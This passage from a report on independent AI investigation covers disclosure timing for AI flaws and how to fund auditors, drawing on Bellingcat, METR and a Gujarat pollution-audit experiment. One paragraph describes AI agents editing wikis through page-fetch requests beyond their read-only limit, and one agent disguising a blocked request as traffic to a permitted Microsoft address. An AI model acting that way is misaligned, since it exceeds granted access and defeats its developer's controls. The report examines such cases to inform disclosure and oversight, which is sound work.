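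Notifying the developer first gives it time to fix a flaw before others can exploit it, and to correct mistakes in the report. But delaying publication leaves users uninformed and gives the developer time to prepare its defence or do nothing. In its policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without notice, but says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

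Evidence from ordinary software suggests that public disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster. A 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosing a security flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This supports publishing after a firm deadline more than publishing immediately, since attackers also learn from what researchers publish. Some AI flaws may also take longer to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model.

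In the case of the German wiki, prompt publication had clear advantages. OpenAI apparently already knew about the messages, and the agents had stopped posting there. Publication also helped volunteers find more sites, as Axios reported, which a private message to OpenAI could not have done.

Publishing the messages also carried risks. OpenAI had tried to limit its agents to requests that fetch web pages, but some old wikis accept edits through such requests, so agents could edit those wikis as well as read them. The messages explained this method and another, described by Willison, in which an agent disguised a blocked request as traffic to a permitted Microsoft address. Other agents with web access could read about both methods, and vandals could try the first on similar wikis. Giving OpenAI and the wikis' hosts a few days' notice would have reduced both risks without giving anyone much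 time to suppress the story.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* governs what the company discloses about its own models. It is voluntary, so a researcher who reports a flaw privately still needs a date after which they can publish without the company's consent. The length of the wait should depend on the effects of publishing. A method for extracting users' private data justifies waiting weeks while the developer fixes the flaw. A finding that a chatbot gives false voting dates may justify only a day or two, because voters who know about the error can check the date elsewhere.

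If an investigator and a developer can't agree on when to publish a flaw, a coordination centre could set the date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for software. By default, it publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has fixed it.

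## Who should pay for independent investigation?

Volunteers mapped the route of the MH17 missile launcher, and the members of Swarmchasers look for traces of AI agents in their spare time. Few people can work unpaid for the two years that Lighthouse Reports spent obtaining and testing welfare models, so longer investigations usually need paid staff.

### What the work costs

The Dutch foundation that runs Bellingcat spent €3.4 million in 2024, ten years after the group's crowdfunded start. Bellingcat's *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) list 32 employees at the end of that year, equivalent to 27.9 full-time posts, so the foundation spent about €122,000 per full-time post. Pay and other staff costs made up 65 per cent of the spending.

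Bellingcat spent about €2.5 million of the total on research and investigations. It published 69 investigations, 27 podcasts and 16 videos that year, so each item cost roughly €22,000. This figure understates the cost because volunteers and members of Bellingcat's online community helped with a quarter of the items, and several companies donated software that the accounts leave out.

Investigating AI developers from the inside costs more. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to its tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Brundage and colleagues later estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff. At that size, it would have spent between $165,000 and $392,000 per person. If METR was smaller in 2024, the true figure is near the top of that range or above it.

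Much of the difference comes from salaries. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and that rising pay at those companies limits its recruitment. The highest salary on METR's 2024 return was about $244,000. Bellingcat paid its founder, Eliot Higgins, €124,000.

At Bellingcat's rate, a group of five would need about €610,000 a year. At METR's, it would need between $0.8 million and $2 million.

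### Where Bellingcat's money comes from

The table covers the Dutch foundation's income of €3.97 million in 2024.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and other non-profits | €1,927,000 | 49% |
| Dutch and Swedish postcode lotteries | €710,000 | 18% |
| Workshops and talks | €539,000 | 14% |
| Individuals | €445,000 | 11% |
| Companies | €286,000 | 7% |
| European Union | €62,000 | 2% |

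Training used to provide a larger share of Bellingcat's income, almost a third in 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2022). In 2024 it still made a surplus of about €283,000 after costs of about €256,000, enough to fund two more full-time posts. But the income is unsteady, since the number of private workshops fell from 50 to 19 in a year. Demand exceeds what Bellingcat's researchers can supply, and teaching takes time away from their investigations.

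The foundation's accounts leave out the largest gift to the Bellingcat group, €4.8 million that its American arm received from StartSmall, the charitable fund of Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. That was 45 per cent of the whole group's income in 2024. It helped Bellingcat build a reserve of €7.3 million, more than its planned spending for 2025. The reserve should make it easier to turn down a donor who wants something in return. That would be much harder for a group that had already committed such a gift to salaries.

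Bellingcat promised in its *Fundraising Policy* (2022) to stay free to criticise its funders and to disclose all its funding sources. It can no longer fully keep the second promise. Russia declared Bellingcat an "undesirable" organisation in 2022, which exposes its donors to prosecution there, and many asked for anonymity. In 2024 anonymous grants from non-profits and companies came to about €2.1 million, a fifth of the group's income. Bellingcat and its accountants know who these donors are. The secrecy is justified, but it means readers have to judge the published evidence without being able to check whether, for example, a technology company that Bellingcat has investigated helped pay for it.

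### The experiment with pollution auditors

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether payment influences auditors, because companies with something to hide may choose different auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

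Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, the economists and the regulator made four changes over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
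- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant could reward or punish its auditor.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The repeat checks made lying risky. If an auditor invented five readings, inspectors had about a 67 per cent chance of rechecking at least one.

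Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the economists' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit, apparently regardless of actual emissions. Under the new system, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This effect is modest by statistical convention, but the experiment changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

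Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly under the new rules but still skewed their figures in favor of plants that paid them directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The economists introduced the central pool together with random assignment and repeat checks, so the Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the whole package works, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the pool. If a developer paid into a pool but still chose its own auditor, it would be relying on an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

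### What carries over to AI

Like a pollution auditor in Gujarat, an AI auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. Repeat checks would be fairly easy to copy in AI audits. A second team could rerun a fifth of an auditor's prompts on the same version of a model, or reread a fifth of the transcripts from an incident.

Other features of the experiment are harder to reproduce. A pollution auditor measures a known substance against a legal limit, while an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure. An AI auditor who wants to please a developer can ask easier questions without falsifying anything. Rechecking the answers wouldn't reveal this, so a neutral body would need to set or review the questions too.

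Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, many auditors and a law that required the audits. Only a few developers make the most capable AI systems, and few groups can examine those systems in depth. Assigning auditors at random makes little difference when only two groups know enough about biological weapons to test for that risk. A developer that takes part voluntarily can also refuse its assigned auditor.

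The experiment provides little evidence about people who take no money from developers, such as the researchers who found the German wiki. Their problem is finding someone else to pay them.

### Foundations and governments

Foundations support most of this work. Grants made up about 99 per cent of Lighthouse Reports' €2.5 million income, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). A foundation usually has no product under investigation, and a grant without conditions lets a group follow an unexpected lead. But foundations change their priorities, and Bellingcat complains that they tend to support a group for only three to five years. Before the funding for its software tools was due to end in 2024, Bellingcat set aside €500,000 to continue the work while it looked for a new funder.

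Donors' investments can also create a conflict of interest. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but the donors it lists include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has supported AI safety work for much longer than Anthropic has existed, and this tie is far weaker than a contract. Still, much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who became rich in technology, so refusing developers' money doesn't completely separate a group from the industry.

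Governments can fund more work than most foundations can. The UK AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year, Brundage and colleagues report, and supports outside groups, including METR. But a government may be reluctant to fund an investigation of its own systems, such as a welfare office's fraud model. Bellingcat refuses money from national governments but accepts it from international bodies such as the EU and the UN. This is sensible for a group that investigates armies, though most of the EU's money also comes from national governments.

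Public grants also bring paperwork that small groups struggle with. For one EU project, Bellingcat had to provide a bank guarantee of €105,545, which would be a sixth of a five-person group's yearly budget.

### Readers, customers and bounties

Reader donations and customer fees come in small amounts from many people, so losing any one donor or customer matters little. Bellingcat's *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025) treats paid workshops and talks as a regular source of income. But a group needs a reputation before it can sell training, and readers are more likely to donate for a famous case than for months of checking a chatbot's answers in Bengali. Selling to customers can also create a conflict of interest, as in NewsGuard's case.

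Bounties pay investigators for results. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in the software it had used to crop pictures. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500 by showing that the software favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. This was a good use of Twitter's money, but the prize would fund a post at Bellingcat for less than two weeks, and everyone who searched and found nothing worked for free. Twitter also chose what outsiders would investigate. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dismissed most of the team that had run the contest.

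### Developers' money and free credits

Developers have the most money to pay for independent investigation, but also the most obvious conflict of interest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, accepts funding from large AI companies, including Google, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Most of its income comes from grants and donations. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. The episode gave people who had trusted the test a good reason to doubt OpenAI's scores, though it doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

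METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an undated post, its founder described it as open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

METR still accepts free use of the companies' models. The credits OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face inquiry were worth about 5 per cent of METR's total spending in 2024. A developer could withdraw such support without breaking any promise of payment. METR could buy the same usage at the public price, but that would leave less money for staff, and METR couldn't get access to unreleased models with money alone.

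METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As in the Hugging Face inquiry, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had affected the report. It allowed a company to withdraw without publicity, seldom contested redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant. Few investigators are this candid. A reasonable editor might have cut the same claims even without a relationship to protect.

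### A levy on developers

Under a levy, all large developers would pay into a fund, and a neutral body would use it to hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. For example, a 0.1 per cent levy on a hypothetical industry revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million, six times what METR spent in 2024.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee can't exceed 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide annual profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI levy would need a different basis, such as revenue or computing power, because a developer can run huge and risky systems while losing money. The EU's fee funds the European Commission's own work, not outside investigators. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated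 the fee, and the EU's General Court ruled for them on procedural grounds in September 2025. A new levy would probably face similar lawsuits.

Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work for losses that an insurance policy covers. It would do less for someone like the operator of the German wiki, who lost hours of unpaid time that insurers are unlikely to cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these payment models because the evidence is so limited, and they call for more research.

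A levy is the most promising way to fund planned audits of the leading developers because it comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It should include repeat checks and, where enough auditors qualify, random assignment. A levy is a poor way to fund chance discoveries, since a committee that has to justify each grant would probably not have paid anyone to look through dormant wikis in August 2026. Unrestricted grants and small donations suit that kind of search better, and they also let investigators examine the neutral body itself.

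### How funding fails

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, lost most of its staff within five years of its founding. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, started it in 2019 with a $5 million gift from the philanthropist Craig Newmark. In December 2023, its researcher David Thiel reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures. Developers with far larger budgets had used the collection to train image generators without reporting the problem. Its owners took it offline after Thiel's report.

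By then Republican politicians had accused the Observatory of helping to censor conservatives, a congressional committee had demanded its records, and it faced several lawsuits. Stamos left as director in late 2023, and in June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the group and letting staff contracts lapse. Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory and said that work on child safety would continue under new leadership. It also acknowledged that the founding grants would soon run out.

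Politics affects who will fund independent investigation. Grants often end after a few years, and few funders want to replace one when the recipient is facing subpoenas. A university with an endowment of more than $35 billion could have paid for a small research team if it had wanted to.

Government money can disappear even faster. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid, and it later closed USAID, the agency that distributed most of it. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, calculated that Congress had set aside $268 million for independent media that year. In 2023 USAID had supported more than 6,000 journalists and about 700 news outlets outside state control. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an international network of investigative journalists, laid off about a fifth of its staff.

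The cuts also hit Burmese newsrooms in exile, whose journalists have the language skills Facebook lacked when hate speech spread in Myanmar. Many of the newsrooms that lost funding had never investigated an AI system, but they employed people who could recognise a dangerous answer in a language few developers test. These people are hard to replace once they find other work.

Bellingcat was less exposed to the cuts because it took no money from national governments. That February, it held an online talk for its community, *Funding Open Source Research* (2025), on where researchers could look for support after the cuts. Groups that had never received American aid also suffered, because those that had lost it began applying to the same foundations.

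### Does the new money reach small groups?

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners announced £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The partners included Anthropic and Amazon, so some of the money came from developers. That October, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme that covers subjects from education to democracy. Independent investigation is only a small part of what either fund could support.

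Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage that promotes audits of AI developers, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. The full amount would pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Unlike METR, AVERI had accepted donations from AI companies' employees, though not from executives.

Little of this funding seems likely to reach a small group that works in Burmese or Yoruba. Several auditing groups set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, and its founding members are all based in the United States or the United Kingdom, according to Brundage and colleagues. A group of five may not have a fundraiser, whereas established groups can afford fundraisers and accountants and know the people who make the grants. Bellingcat, for example, planned to hire two more fundraisers in 2025.

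Bellingcat has had some success in spreading its methods. One donor paid it about €177,000 for a guest lecture and 15 workshops in Latin America, Africa and the Caucasus. About 400 people attended, so the training cost roughly €440 per person. But training alone doesn't pay anyone to investigate afterwards. Bellingcat also acknowledged in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that the war in Gaza had disrupted its plan to do more research in Latin America and Africa.

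A fund for such investigators could be small. Fifty grants of €20,000 would cost €1 million, about a fifth of what StartSmall gave Bellingcat in one year. In many countries, one grant could pay a local journalist for several months. A grant could also pay a few native speakers to check a chatbot's answers before an election. The funder would need to accept short applications in the applicants' own languages and expect many investigators to find nothing.
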